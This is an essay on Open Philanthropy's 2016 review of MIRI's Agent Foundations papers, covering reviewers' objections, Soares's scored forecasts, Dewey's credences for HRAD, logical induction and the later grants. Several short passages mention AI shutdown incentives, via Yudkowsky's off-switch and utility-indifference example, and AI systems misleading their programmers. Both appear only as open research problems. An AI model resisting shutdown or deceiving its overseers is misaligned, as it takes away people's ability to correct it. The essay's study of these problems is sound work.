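regret after n predictions = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any forecaster)

A good learner's average regret should shrink to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a case in which even a forecaster that makes the best possible predictions cannot achieve this.

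The case uses fair coins. Everyone predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and the fourth 1,000 times, and nobody sees how a coin landed until all the predictions for it are in. A forecaster who gives heads a probability p loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. A cautious forecaster always answers 0.5 and loses 0.25 each time. Two gamblers are always certain, one of heads and the other of tails, and lose either 0 or 1. Suppose the coins land tails, tails, heads, tails. The forecasters' running totals are then:

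| Coin | Result | Predictions | Cautious | Always heads | Always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Tails | 10 | 2.75 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | Heads | 100 | 27.75 | 11 | 100 |
| 4 | Tails | 1,000 | 277.75 | 1,011 | 100 |

No forecast for an unseen fair coin is better than 0.5. Yet the cautious forecaster's regret is 16.75 after the third coin and 177.75 after the fourth, or 0.15 and 0.16 per prediction. The average does not fall toward zero, because the latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of the predictions so far, and one of the gamblers always predicts that coin correctly.

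A learner that uses exponential weighting does even worse. This standard method averages the forecasters' predictions, giving a forecaster with total loss L a weight of, for instance, e^(−L). After two coins, the weights are 1 for "always tails", 0.064 for the cautious forecaster and 0.00002 for "always heads". The learner therefore gives heads a probability of about 3% in all 100 predictions of the third coin. The coin lands heads, and the learner loses about 94 while the cautious forecaster loses 25. "Always heads" is now ahead by 16.75 and gets almost all the weight, so the learner is nearly certain of heads in all 1,000 predictions of the fourth coin. That coin lands tails, and the learner loses almost 1,000. The learner will sometimes be lucky, but a learner that is nearly certain about a fair coin loses 0.5 per prediction on average, twice as much as the cautious forecaster.

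An obvious fix is to give later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts equally. This works for these batches, but the authors pointed out that it would fail if the batches grew faster.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a chain of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one was known, so every coin counts once. After 100 coins the cautious forecaster has lost 25 and each gambler about 50. EvOp follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison. According to the main theorem, if some forecaster makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence of the results, EvOp's losses on that subsequence approach that forecaster's. EvOp is slow because the result of the 100th coin arrives only after about 10⁹⁹ predictions. The authors also had no guarantee for cases where the best available forecaster is good but not the best possible,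 and they had not fully extended the theory from random coins to fixed facts such as the digits of pi.

The first external reviewer thought the published proof did not establish the theorem, although considerable effort could probably fix it. The main problem was in Lemma 7, which states that a forecaster who makes the best possible predictions never looks worse than its rivals by more than some fixed amount. The proof treats the comparison as a random walk whose steps average zero. The reviewer objected that some quantities in the proof depended on the total number of comparisons, which is information about the future. Knowing that total could give information about the next result, in which case the steps need not average zero. The proof also used a random number of comparisons in an inequality that holds only for fixed numbers. Finally, it assumed without argument that the quantities formed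 a Markov chain, a sequence in which each value depends on the past only through the value just before it.

Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted clarifications confirming that the disputed quantities depend only on what the learner has already observed, and that they do form a Markov chain. The current proof also derives a bound for each fixed number of comparisons and adds the bounds together, as the reviewer had suggested to repair the inequality. The gaps the reviewer found in the argument were real, but the theorem apparently still holds.

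The same reviewer asked why the authors had not studied exponential weighting, "the simplest algorithm of all". Soares replied that they had designed the coin example to show that the algorithm fails, and the calculation above confirms that it does. But the paper mentions such methods only in general terms, so a specialist could fairly complain that it never discusses the first method they would try.

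The external reviewers disagreed about whether anyone had worked on the problem before. One knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The other listed several, and noted that a 2013 theorem by Joulani, György and Szepesvári allows unbounded delays as long as they grow more slowly than the number of predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues had described that work as limited to bounded delays, and the current version of their paper still describes it that way. The theorem does not cover their coin example, because just before the fourth result arrives the learner is missing 1,000 of 1,111 results. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) later described how a single learner can adapt its learning rate to unbounded delays by tracking how many results are outstanding.

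The second external reviewer also doubted the coin argument. The reviewer defined regret in a random environment as a difference between expected losses, which gives the cautious forecaster no regret. Its expected loss over the first three coins is 27.75, against 55.5 for either gambler. Garrabrant and colleagues had compared it with whichever forecaster was luckiest. Both definitions are legitimate, so the example is weaker evidence against regret as a measure than they suggested, but it is still good evidence against exponential weighting, which does badly under either definition. Soares did not defend the paper's definition and said he agreed with almost everything in the review.

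The first reviewer thought the set-up did not match its purpose. If all the computations are of one kind, the reviewer argued, the learner eventually gets enough results that the delays don't matter. If they are of several kinds, it needs a way to tell which kind is coming next, and the reviewer could find none in the paper. The reviewer also found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a theory about reasoners that lack it. Soares explained that MIRI had in mind a process that runs every possible program and outputs each result as it arrives, along with the program's number and the time it took. The learner tries to predict the programs that are predictable. He acknowledged that this was a "weird setup", and said that the paper's result was not very large but was less trivial than the reviewer had recognised.

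Both external reviewers estimated how hard the work would be to reproduce. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. But the other thought an expert, such as a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor, would need a couple of weeks, and then another month or two to write a formally correct proof.

The reviewers were partly estimating the time for different tasks. The reviewer who said a day or two described the main result as an algorithm that finishes in finite time, which is much weaker than the theorem about approaching the best forecaster. The other reviewer's estimate included the careful argument about probabilities, which that reviewer thought the authors had got wrong. MIRI's figure of less than a week for the proof was for a version with gaps, so it probably understates the effort too. Even by the longest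 estimate, however, this was a fairly small piece of work.

The adviser reached much the same opinion for a different reason. Machine learning researchers already knew that if some forecaster is right about every kind of case, a learner can train on one mix of cases and do well on another. The theorem assumes such a forecaster, so it more or less assumes that lessons from short computations carry over to long ones. The adviser thought this did not address the real difficulty of logical uncertainty, and chose between "less promising than usual" and "no special claim to relevance". The adviser also listed six pieces of work that did more for learning with limited computation, but warned that the list was very biased. Four were by Christiano or Steinhardt, both advisers to the funder.

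This adviser was kinder to the general subject and thought someone should be exploring it, whatever the merits of MIRI's approach. But the adviser doubted that a theory of logical uncertainty would help an AI system reason about what would happen if it acted differently. Soares disagreed, and gave the example of two identical programs that each choose once whether to cooperate with the other. Each should recognize that the other will make the same choice. But a program's code already determines its choice, so one of the two options is logically impossible, and the program has to weigh both without knowing which one that is. To do this, it has to assign probabilities to claims whose truth or falsity already follows from logic.

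MIRI later combined the advantages of both papers on logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016).

### The total

Open Philanthropy described the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. After discussing the papers with its advisers, it judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more in that time.

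This unit suits *Asymptotic Convergence*, which reviewers had measured in days and weeks of a student's or young researcher's time. It works poorly for *Proof-Producing Reflection*, because that paper's external reviewer thought only about 20 people could each do the work in less than a year, and estimated that the world's universities could train only a few more such people each year.

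## Whether the reviews could tell progress from its absence

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI warned it before the reviews came in that neither the academics nor the advisers were likely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it saw no compelling alternative to add to its existing efforts, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

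An institute that had made no progress would also have had good reason to give the same warning. But MIRI also supplied an argument from its senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and forecasts from Soares, and readers can compare both with the published reviews.

### Ideas that look obvious afterwards

Yudkowsky made his argument in an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the review and that Soares later excerpted. His example was an AI's off switch. At first people only joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Then someone recognises the open problem of building an agent with no incentive to make its operators switch it off or to stop them from doing so, which is known as utility indifference. Later someone solves the problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later someone finds a version that works with real machine learning. Yudkowsky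 thought that progress in 2016 mostly meant moving from the joke to recognising the open problem. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because anyone who had read it knew there was a problem to solve.

He expected the methods that eventually make AI safe to have "very simple cores" that take about three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would read the explanation and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He compared these methods to causal models, whose central idea is simple even though Judea Pearl proved many difficult results about them. When MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, he took this as a sign that its researchers were still confused and grasping at complicated results.

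This was a fair warning about the review form's question on difficulty, because ideas look easier in hindsight. But trivial ideas look obvious too, and a reviewer can't use the argument to tell them from real progress. The argument also makes the best review awkward for MIRI. The external reviewer of *Proof-Producing Reflection* admired it partly because few people could have done the work, which on Yudkowsky's view suggests that MIRI was still floundering in that area.

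Yudkowsky did name one benefit that a reviewer can observe when he wrote that much of the value lies in posing problems crisply enough for people to see that they are open. *Proof-Producing Reflection* did well by this standard. One adviser thought its problem of an operating system that must never overwrite a file was a natural one, and the external reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written. The two papers on logical uncertainty did badly. The first external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* could not see why its conditions were the right ones. The first external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why forecasters sometimes abstain, why there must be infinitely many of them, and why the theorem needs a particular kind of loss. Yudkowsky's argument can explain the reviewers' boredom with these papers but not their confusion.

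He later applied a similar test to other people's work. In a September 2021 chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he complained that most alignment research taught him nothing he "could not have said in advance of the paper being written". He made exceptions for a few people, including Christiano and Olah, two of the advisers on the 2016 review. This doesn't contradict his 2016 warning, which was about reviewers who lacked the years of experience he had. But a funder cannot check what Yudkowsky would have said in advance, just as it cannot check what a reviewer could have thought of.

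### Soares's forecasts

Soares gave probabilities for each paper, but said he had not thought very hard about them. Beckstead had offered four possible verdicts, but Soares used only "bad", "meh" and "good". He expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble those MIRI already had from IJCAI, a large AI conference, and to describe the paper as well written and correct, but not clearly hard and without a clear application.

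The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. For each possible verdict, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if that verdict occurred or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of the squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Soares gave *Proof-Producing Reflection* a 25% chance of "bad", 65% of "meh" and 10% of "good". If its review counts as good, he scores

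(0.25 − 0)² + (0.65 − 0)² + (0.10 − 1)² = 1.295

The reviewers did not use Beckstead's labels, so someone has to assign them. One reasonable assignment gives these scores:

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | What the external reviewer thought | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25 / 65 / 10 | "An important milestone" | Good | 1.30 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 / 60 / 20 | Correct, but not particularly interesting | Meh | 0.24 |
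| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 / 60 / 20 | "Not extremely impressed" | Meh | 0.24 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35 / 57 / 8 | Proof does not establish the theorem | Bad | 0.75 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35 / 57 / 8 | Adds "very little" to what is known | Bad | 0.75 |

The mean is 0.66. Someone who knew nothing about the papers and gave each verdict a probability of one third would score 0.67.

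This near-tie depends heavily on the labels. The first reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* suspected that the proof could be fixed and knew of no earlier version of the result, so labelling that review "meh" would also be defensible and would lower the mean to 0.57. The first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* listed five objections and saw no obvious way to meet them, and labelling that review "bad" instead would raise the mean to 0.82. *Proof-Producing Reflection* contributes about two fifths of the total, and without it the mean is 0.50.

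Five reviews are also too few to show whether Soares was a good forecaster. If his probabilities were exactly right and the five verdicts were independent, he would score 0.54 on average but still do worse than the ignorant guesser about 27% of the time.

Soares's probabilities implied roughly one good review, three mehs and one bad, and the table has one, two and two. He was close on the overall mix but wrong about which paper would do well. His written comments help explain why. He expected most reviewers not to understand *Proof-Producing Reflection*, and a few to object that Gödel had shown it to be impossible. Open Philanthropy's reviewer understood it well and explained how it avoids Gödel's obstacle. Soares also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer thought the proof did not establish the result, and the other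 was not convinced that all the arguments were rigorous. He was right that reviewers would complain about the lack of standard simplifications from online learning.

### How much a lukewarm review should change

A funder needs to know how much more probable a lukewarm review is if there has been progress than if there has not. This is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability is 0.8 with progress and 0.9 without it, and that the funder starts out thinking progress is as likely as not. After a lukewarm review, the probability of progress is

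(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 47%

The review shifted the funder's estimate by three percentage points. If MIRI's warning was even roughly correct, a lukewarm review was weak evidence against it.

With the same numbers, an enthusiastic review has a probability of 0.2 if there was progress and 0.1 if there wasn't, so it would raise the funder's estimated probability of progress from 50% to 67%. The funder expects a lukewarm review 85% of the time and an enthusiastic one 15% of the time. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how often the funder expects each review, is exactly the original 50%.

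Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) uses probability theory to show that the average of the estimates someone expects to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the estimate they hold now. It follows that a result cannot support a conclusion if the opposite result would support it too. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous.

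The rule also applies to MIRI's warning. If a lukewarm review has a probability of 0.9 with or without progress, an enthusiastic one has a probability of 0.1 either way, and neither should change the funder's mind. Anyone who says that no feasible review could count against MIRI's work must therefore accept that none could support it. Donors would then have to rely on their trust in MIRI's researchers or wait.

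The forecasts by MIRI's Soares only make sense if informed readers can sometimes recognise progress, in which case their failure to see it is some evidence that it is absent. He gave a 45% chance that the advisers would consider *Inductive Coherence* good progress on MIRI's agenda, and 50% for *Proof-Producing Reflection*. He thought it 70% likely that Christiano would see the two papers on logical uncertainty, taken together, as legitimate progress. He put the chance of a good external review at 40% or more for the grain of truth paper, which Open Philanthropy left out. Both advisers who reviewed *Proof-Producing Reflection* saw progress. The published adviser reviews of the two logical uncertainty papers said the papers did little about the problems they addressed, although Soares had given only a 15% chance of a "bad" verdict on the progress in *Inductive Coherence*.

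Open Philanthropy also let a review count in MIRI's favour. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it called one very positive review of logical induction "a significant update". An unexpected result should change an estimate more than an expected one, so this was consistent with treating the lukewarm 2016 reviews as weak evidence, provided they were still given some weight.

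### Errors, missed literature and difficulty

The calculation treats every lukewarm review alike, but some findings in the reviews do not depend on whether the reviewer liked the work. A specialist can spot a gap in a proof without caring about AI risk. A false main theorem would have been strong evidence against *Asymptotic Convergence*, whatever MIRI said about its purpose. The reviewer instead found gaps that MIRI could repair. They show that MIRI had checked the proof less carefully than Soares believed, but they are little evidence of whether the theorem was worth proving.

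Claims about missed literature can also be checked. The external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* disagreed about how much earlier work there was, but the first one listed nine papers and theses, some of which Garrabrant and colleagues had not cited. Anyone can settle that disagreement by reading them, which isn't possible when reviewers disagree about whether a theorem is interesting. The second reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* also pointed to uncited research on proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. Soares accepted that MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield", but insisted that some of the differences from standard online learning mattered to them. The omissions are good evidence that MIRI was isolated, and weaker evidence that it had achieved little.

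Estimates of difficulty only partly avoid the problem because they leave out the work of posing the question, which Yudkowsky thought was the valuable part.

The most damaging comments were about whether the mathematics fitted its stated purpose. The first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was working on how a reasoner with limited computing power should make decisions, found the problem of computing probabilities under such limits very interesting, and was enthusiastic about the general area MIRI was exploring. The reviewer wanted a solution to a problem close to MIRI's, so indifference to the subject does not explain the verdict that this paper did not help. A longer conversation might have changed that opinion, but the objections were specific enough for MIRI to answer in writing, and Soares left most of them unanswered.

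### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

The argument continued publicly on the Effective Altruism Forum in autumn 2016. A MIRI staff member had said the funder's review mainly addressed whether Agent Foundations was useful and whether MIRI had made good progress on it. One critic replied that the review's findings were unfavorable on both questions. The critic was more worried about the quality of the work than its relevance, reasoning that AI risk is obscure enough to justify trying several approaches. They could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, given the outside academics, Dewey's 100 hours and the involvement of two people who had worked with MIRI before. The critic also thought that if even experts needed long conversations with MIRI before they could appreciate its research, MIRI began to resemble a mystical tradition.

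Soares agreed that the write-up was quite critical, and that the theorems in the two papers on logical uncertainty were fairly easy to prove once someone was looking for them. But he thought the achievement was in the work that led to them. Garrabrant had started from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and noticed that it fails when it has to reason about itself. He then identified the two papers' requirements as abilities that might fix this, and noticed that the most straightforward way of getting either one ruled out the other. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged the short step from there to a working algorithm. Separating the two abilities was one of the key insights behind logical induction.

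Soares had already written in his forecasts that *Asymptotic Convergence* was exciting mostly in the context of the other paper, so his reply was not an excuse made up afterwards. *Logical Induction* then appeared and combined the two papers' advantages. His reply is therefore strong on the question of progress, and it shows a weakness in reviewing papers one at a time. But a funder cannot give full credit for a step until it can see where the step leads. Open Philanthropy had heard logical induction presented, and said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until MIRI had written it up. The reply also did not address relevance, because a larger theorem about ideal reasoning faces the same doubts about whether anyone will use it to build safe AI.

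Soares himself thought that risk-averse donors were right to wait for clearer successes. The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. The critic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

In another exchange, a commenter objected to the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student. The commenter would have been ecstatic if a bright student, with no guidance beyond being told to work on AI safety, had produced MIRI's output in one to three years. The commenter thought the important question was whether MIRI was building a useful theory, and suspected that the reviewers had instead judged how impressive the theorems were. One of the funder's reviewers answered that they cared a lot about theory-building, and quoted the external reviewers' questions about why MIRI's definitions were the right ones. The commenter largely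 conceded the point, but still saw a difference in how to treat unclear writing. The commenter gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and thought Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI could not explain the value of the work clearly, the work might not have much value.

### Whether poor communication explains the verdicts

Dewey took up this question in 2017, when he published his own assessment of HRAD on the same forum. He thought MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained some of the lack of interest, but not most of it. Reviewers put off by style or reputation would probably have misdescribed the papers and dismissed them all, but he found the reviewers' summaries thoughtful and generally accurate, and some reviewers had admired *Proof-Producing Reflection*. He was only moderately confident of this about the academics, whom he had dealt with less, and more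 confident about the advisers, after long discussions with them. The advisers' opinion was probably the most important single piece of evidence for him.

He also compared HRAD with MIRI's other topics. Academics had taken up MIRI's work on specifying what an AI system should value and on building systems that accept correction. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had made aligning an AI system's values with people's a central theme of his work. MIRI had proposed these topics in much the same style as HRAD, so style could not fully explain HRAD's poor reception. The comparison is informative but imperfect, because the other topics are easier to explain without mathematical logic.

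Dewey's first argument seems too generous to the reviews. Two advisers' reviews of a logical uncertainty paper are public, and neither adviser was sure how MIRI connected the work to AI risk. One offered guesses, which Soares said were partly right but missed his main reason. When Dewey wrote up his own understanding partway through the investigation, Soares was surprised to find many places where it differed from what he had meant to convey. Open Philanthropy also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That could be because the work takes years to understand, or because Christiano was a former collaborator.

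Still, poor communication can explain the verdicts only if a better explanation would have changed them. Dewey eventually wrote a summary of the case for HRAD that Soares called decent, but Dewey remained doubtful. By then the disagreement was mostly about how advanced AI would work and whether other approaches could make it safe.

Dewey also gave the best counterexample to his own argument, which was MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. He was fairly sure this work was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. AI researchers could neglect good work by MIRI too. He thought the cases differed because a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the decision theory and thought well of it, while HRAD had no comparable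 support among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy said that the favourable reviewer of logical induction was the first outstanding machine learning researcher it had found who was interested in AI safety and so excited about MIRI's technical work.

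## How the verdicts turned into grants, 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy set the size of its first grant to MIRI in 2016 using the lukewarm reviews, Dewey's study and its own long acquaintance with the institute. It had not yet received the enthusiastic review of logical induction.

### $500,000 in 2016

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure was based on MIRI's plans. Soares had said he would stop spending time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, so another $1.5 million would have brought its budget into that range. Open Philanthropy would probably have promised the money for two years.

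It turned this option down mainly because of its reservations about Agent Foundations, and gave $500,000 for one year. It chose the amount it felt would most accurately signal its attitude to MIRI, and expected to give similar sums to academic groups that were strong but not among the strongest. It did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as the research of those groups.

The funder still funded MIRI after these reviews, partly because it had doubts about the reviews themselves. MIRI had worked on the subject for years while hardly anyone else did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its work. The funder also gave weight to Christiano's relative optimism. And the reviews could soon be out of date, because most of MIRI's researchers were recent hires and some were starting on a second agenda, closer to machine learning, that had produced too little to review.

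Other reasons would have applied even if the reviews had been perfectly reliable:

- MIRI had written publicly and in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention.
- It was adding to the number of people who thought carefully about AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from places where they might do more good, and its unusual pessimism made the field more varied.
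- It had helped other useful projects to start, including two that Open Philanthropy was by then funding.
- It could put new money to use quickly.
- Its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to pay for that.

Open Philanthropy put no dollar value on any of these, and said only that payment for MIRI's time would not have justified the whole sum. But its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work on alignment. MIRI was therefore likely to receive something however bad the reviews were, and the reviews probably determined how far below $1.5 million the grant would be. Apart from the papers, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and it worried that only one of MIRI's staff had much practical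 experience with machine learning.

The doubts about the reviews mattered because of how the funder thought about risk. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy regarded a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as equally good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. A funder with this attitude can believe a discouraging review and still make the grant, as long as the review doesn't rule out a very large benefit. But almost any sufficiently ambitious project has some chance of such a benefit, so the funder still needs a reason to prefer this one.

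The published verdict may also have affected what other donors gave. MIRI had expected $1.6 million to $2 million from them in 2016. Four days before the end of its autumn fundraiser, Soares reported that it had raised about $384,000, perhaps 35% to 60% of what past fundraisers would have suggested. Other donors had given about $1.02 million so far that year, at least $580,000 less than expected. The year was not over, but the shortfall was already larger than the grant. Soares wondered whether donors were leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI or taking the grant as a sign to give less. The critic who had bet against MIRI suspected that a mixed review from a respected organisation had made them less enthusiastic, but nobody established the cause.

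Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after one year, and planned a more thorough reassessment after two. To renew at that point, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### Dewey's 10%

Dewey's assessment of HRAD, which he posted in mid-2017, supplied much of the reasoning that the 2016 write-up had left out. He was giving his own opinion, and warned that colleagues, advisers and MIRI's staff disagreed with parts of it. He expressed his conclusions as credences, or degrees of belief, all of them rough:

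| What Dewey took into account | What he was estimating | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of the theory | HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| Also, how few AI researchers supported it | Mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Also, other approaches to alignment | Mature HRAD would be very helpful | About 10% |

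The best case Dewey could make for HRAD rested on the value of fundamental understanding. Advanced AI will have huge effects, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Dewey found this argument appealing because basic science driven by a sense of confusion has an outstanding record, including the work of Faraday, Einstein and Turing.

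Dewey doubted that HRAD would produce a usable theory. He knew of no case in which a complete description of reasoning, built up from axioms, had helped someone design an AI system or correct a fault in one. AIXI, the obvious test, had not been applicable to real systems, although two very accomplished machine learning researchers told him it was a useful source of inspiration. A practical system could at best approximate such a theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. One might describe a neural network as an approximation of some ideal method of prediction and still learn nothing about how the network could fail. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning systems of 2017.

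The shortage of supporters among AI researchers lowered the figure to about 20%. Dewey said he did not know how many supporters would change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

Dewey lowered his estimate to 10% because of an alternative he called "learning to reason from humans", which he based largely on Christiano's writing. If this approach worked, HRAD would have little left to contribute. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The system would not need to imitate human judgement perfectly, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Developers could also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them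 and check with a human. Dewey liked that the approach suited existing machine learning methods and did not require researchers to spot and formally solve every important problem of reasoning in advance.

He thought there was about a 75% chance that other research of this kind was more promising than HRAD. He was unsure partly because learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to keep safe once a system far surpassed humans, and partly because some piece of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary. A commenter suggested that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it, and asked how a system restricted to reasoning that humans approve of could compete with an unrestricted one. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for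 MIRI too.

Dewey and MIRI differed most on this point. Christiano had put the chance that his approach could work at about 50%, and described MIRI's position as "obviously not". MIRI thought the possible designs for smarter-than-human AI varied very widely, and that people could align only a small share of them. Someone who agreed with MIRI would see no reason to halve the estimate in the last step, and would leave it at 20%.

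Soares wanted to change one step in Dewey's summary of the case for HRAD, the one about small mistakes. He worried about choices that look minor early in a design and later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later. He did not think AI software had to be free of bugs or proved safe. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it could not build advanced AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

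He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which helps machine learning researchers justify and choose their methods. Dewey then asked for examples of failures that HRAD would prevent. MIRI answered that there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure. It expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures, including systems that mislead their programmers. This position is coherent, but it helps explain why the advisers had found it hard in 2016 to say which obstacle each paper addressed.

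Dewey's 10% was the chance that HRAD would be very helpful if it reached maturity. The chance that any particular grant would make AI safer was lower, because the research might stall or the grant might add little to it. For instance, if HRAD had a one in three chance of maturing, the 10% would become about 3%. Dewey's respect for MIRI's researchers raised his figure considerably. He thought it would be wrong to assign a very low probability, such as 1%, to their views being closer to the truth than his.

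Even so, 10% was enough for him to support some of the work. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference if the research proved important. MIRI needed money, whereas other AI safety grants also took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. But he expected most of the value of AI safety funding at that time to come from drawing skilled people into the field, and HRAD attracted few of them. He wanted enough HRAD research to continue for people to find out whether he had underrated it. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about funding more.

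### What a logical inductor is

*Logical Induction*, the result that changed Open Philanthropy's mind, had appeared by then. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and anyone can buy or sell shares that are worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process slowly produces proofs. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling, and it is efficient if a program can compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

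For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Before the statement is proved, the trader can lose only what it has paid so far. Afterward it gains 50 cents a day, so these prices are exploitable.

The same rule produces both abilities that MIRI had been unable to combine. If two sentences cannot both be true but their prices keep adding up to $1.20, a trader can sell a share of each and never owe more than $1 on the pair. If shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" keep selling at 30 cents for later and later digits, a trader can sell those too. It will have to pay out on about one in ten, and it can limit its losses by staking only a fraction of its money at a time. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to fit both logical relations and statistical patterns.

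Garrabrant and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that finds such prices. They allowed only traders whose orders change smoothly with prices, so a trader that buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines the traders into one, includes more of them each day, and sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

*Logical Induction* answers one of the 2016 complaints, from a reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* who had seen no reason to prefer its three conditions to any others. *Logical Induction* starts from a single condition, similar to one that philosophers have long used to justify ordinary probability theory, and derives ten other desirable properties from it. The complaints about usefulness still apply. The guarantees concern what happens eventually, with poor limits on how long it takes, and the paper calls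 the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### $3.75 million in 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) lists Beckstead, who had led the first investigation, as the investigator again. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the annual $1.25 million was half of what MIRI conservatively estimated it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The grant was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere, because Open Philanthropy preferred not to let an organisation become too dependent on its funding.

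The new grant provided two and a half times as much per year as the old one and five sixths as much as the grant Open Philanthropy had refused to make in 2016. It also ran a year longer than the refused grant would have.

Open Philanthropy said it had acted sooner than expected, largely because of the outstanding machine learning researcher's review of logical induction. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it said there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It also said that it would not normally give another lab a comparable grant based on such a review alone, and that this review mattered because it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, goals and unusual perspective.

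The favourable review of logical induction did not provide the first two things that Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 it would probably look for after two years. A favourable review of the mathematics does not in itself strengthen the case for relevance, and logical induction was not part of the machine learning agenda. Open Philanthropy could renew after one year without any of the things it planned to look for, and had said that it probably would. But a three-year grant committed it well past the date of the planned reassessment.

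Dewey's figures also suggest that one supporter should not have changed much. The shortage of supporters had lowered his estimate for HRAD by only five percentage points. Without that reduction, his final estimate would have been 12.5% instead of 10%, assuming the last step still halved it. The grant makes more sense if the review made Open Philanthropy more confident in an estimate it already had. It was relying on Dewey's judgement and its respect for MIRI's staff, and a small chance of great value is easier to act on when an outstanding outside researcher also sees that value.

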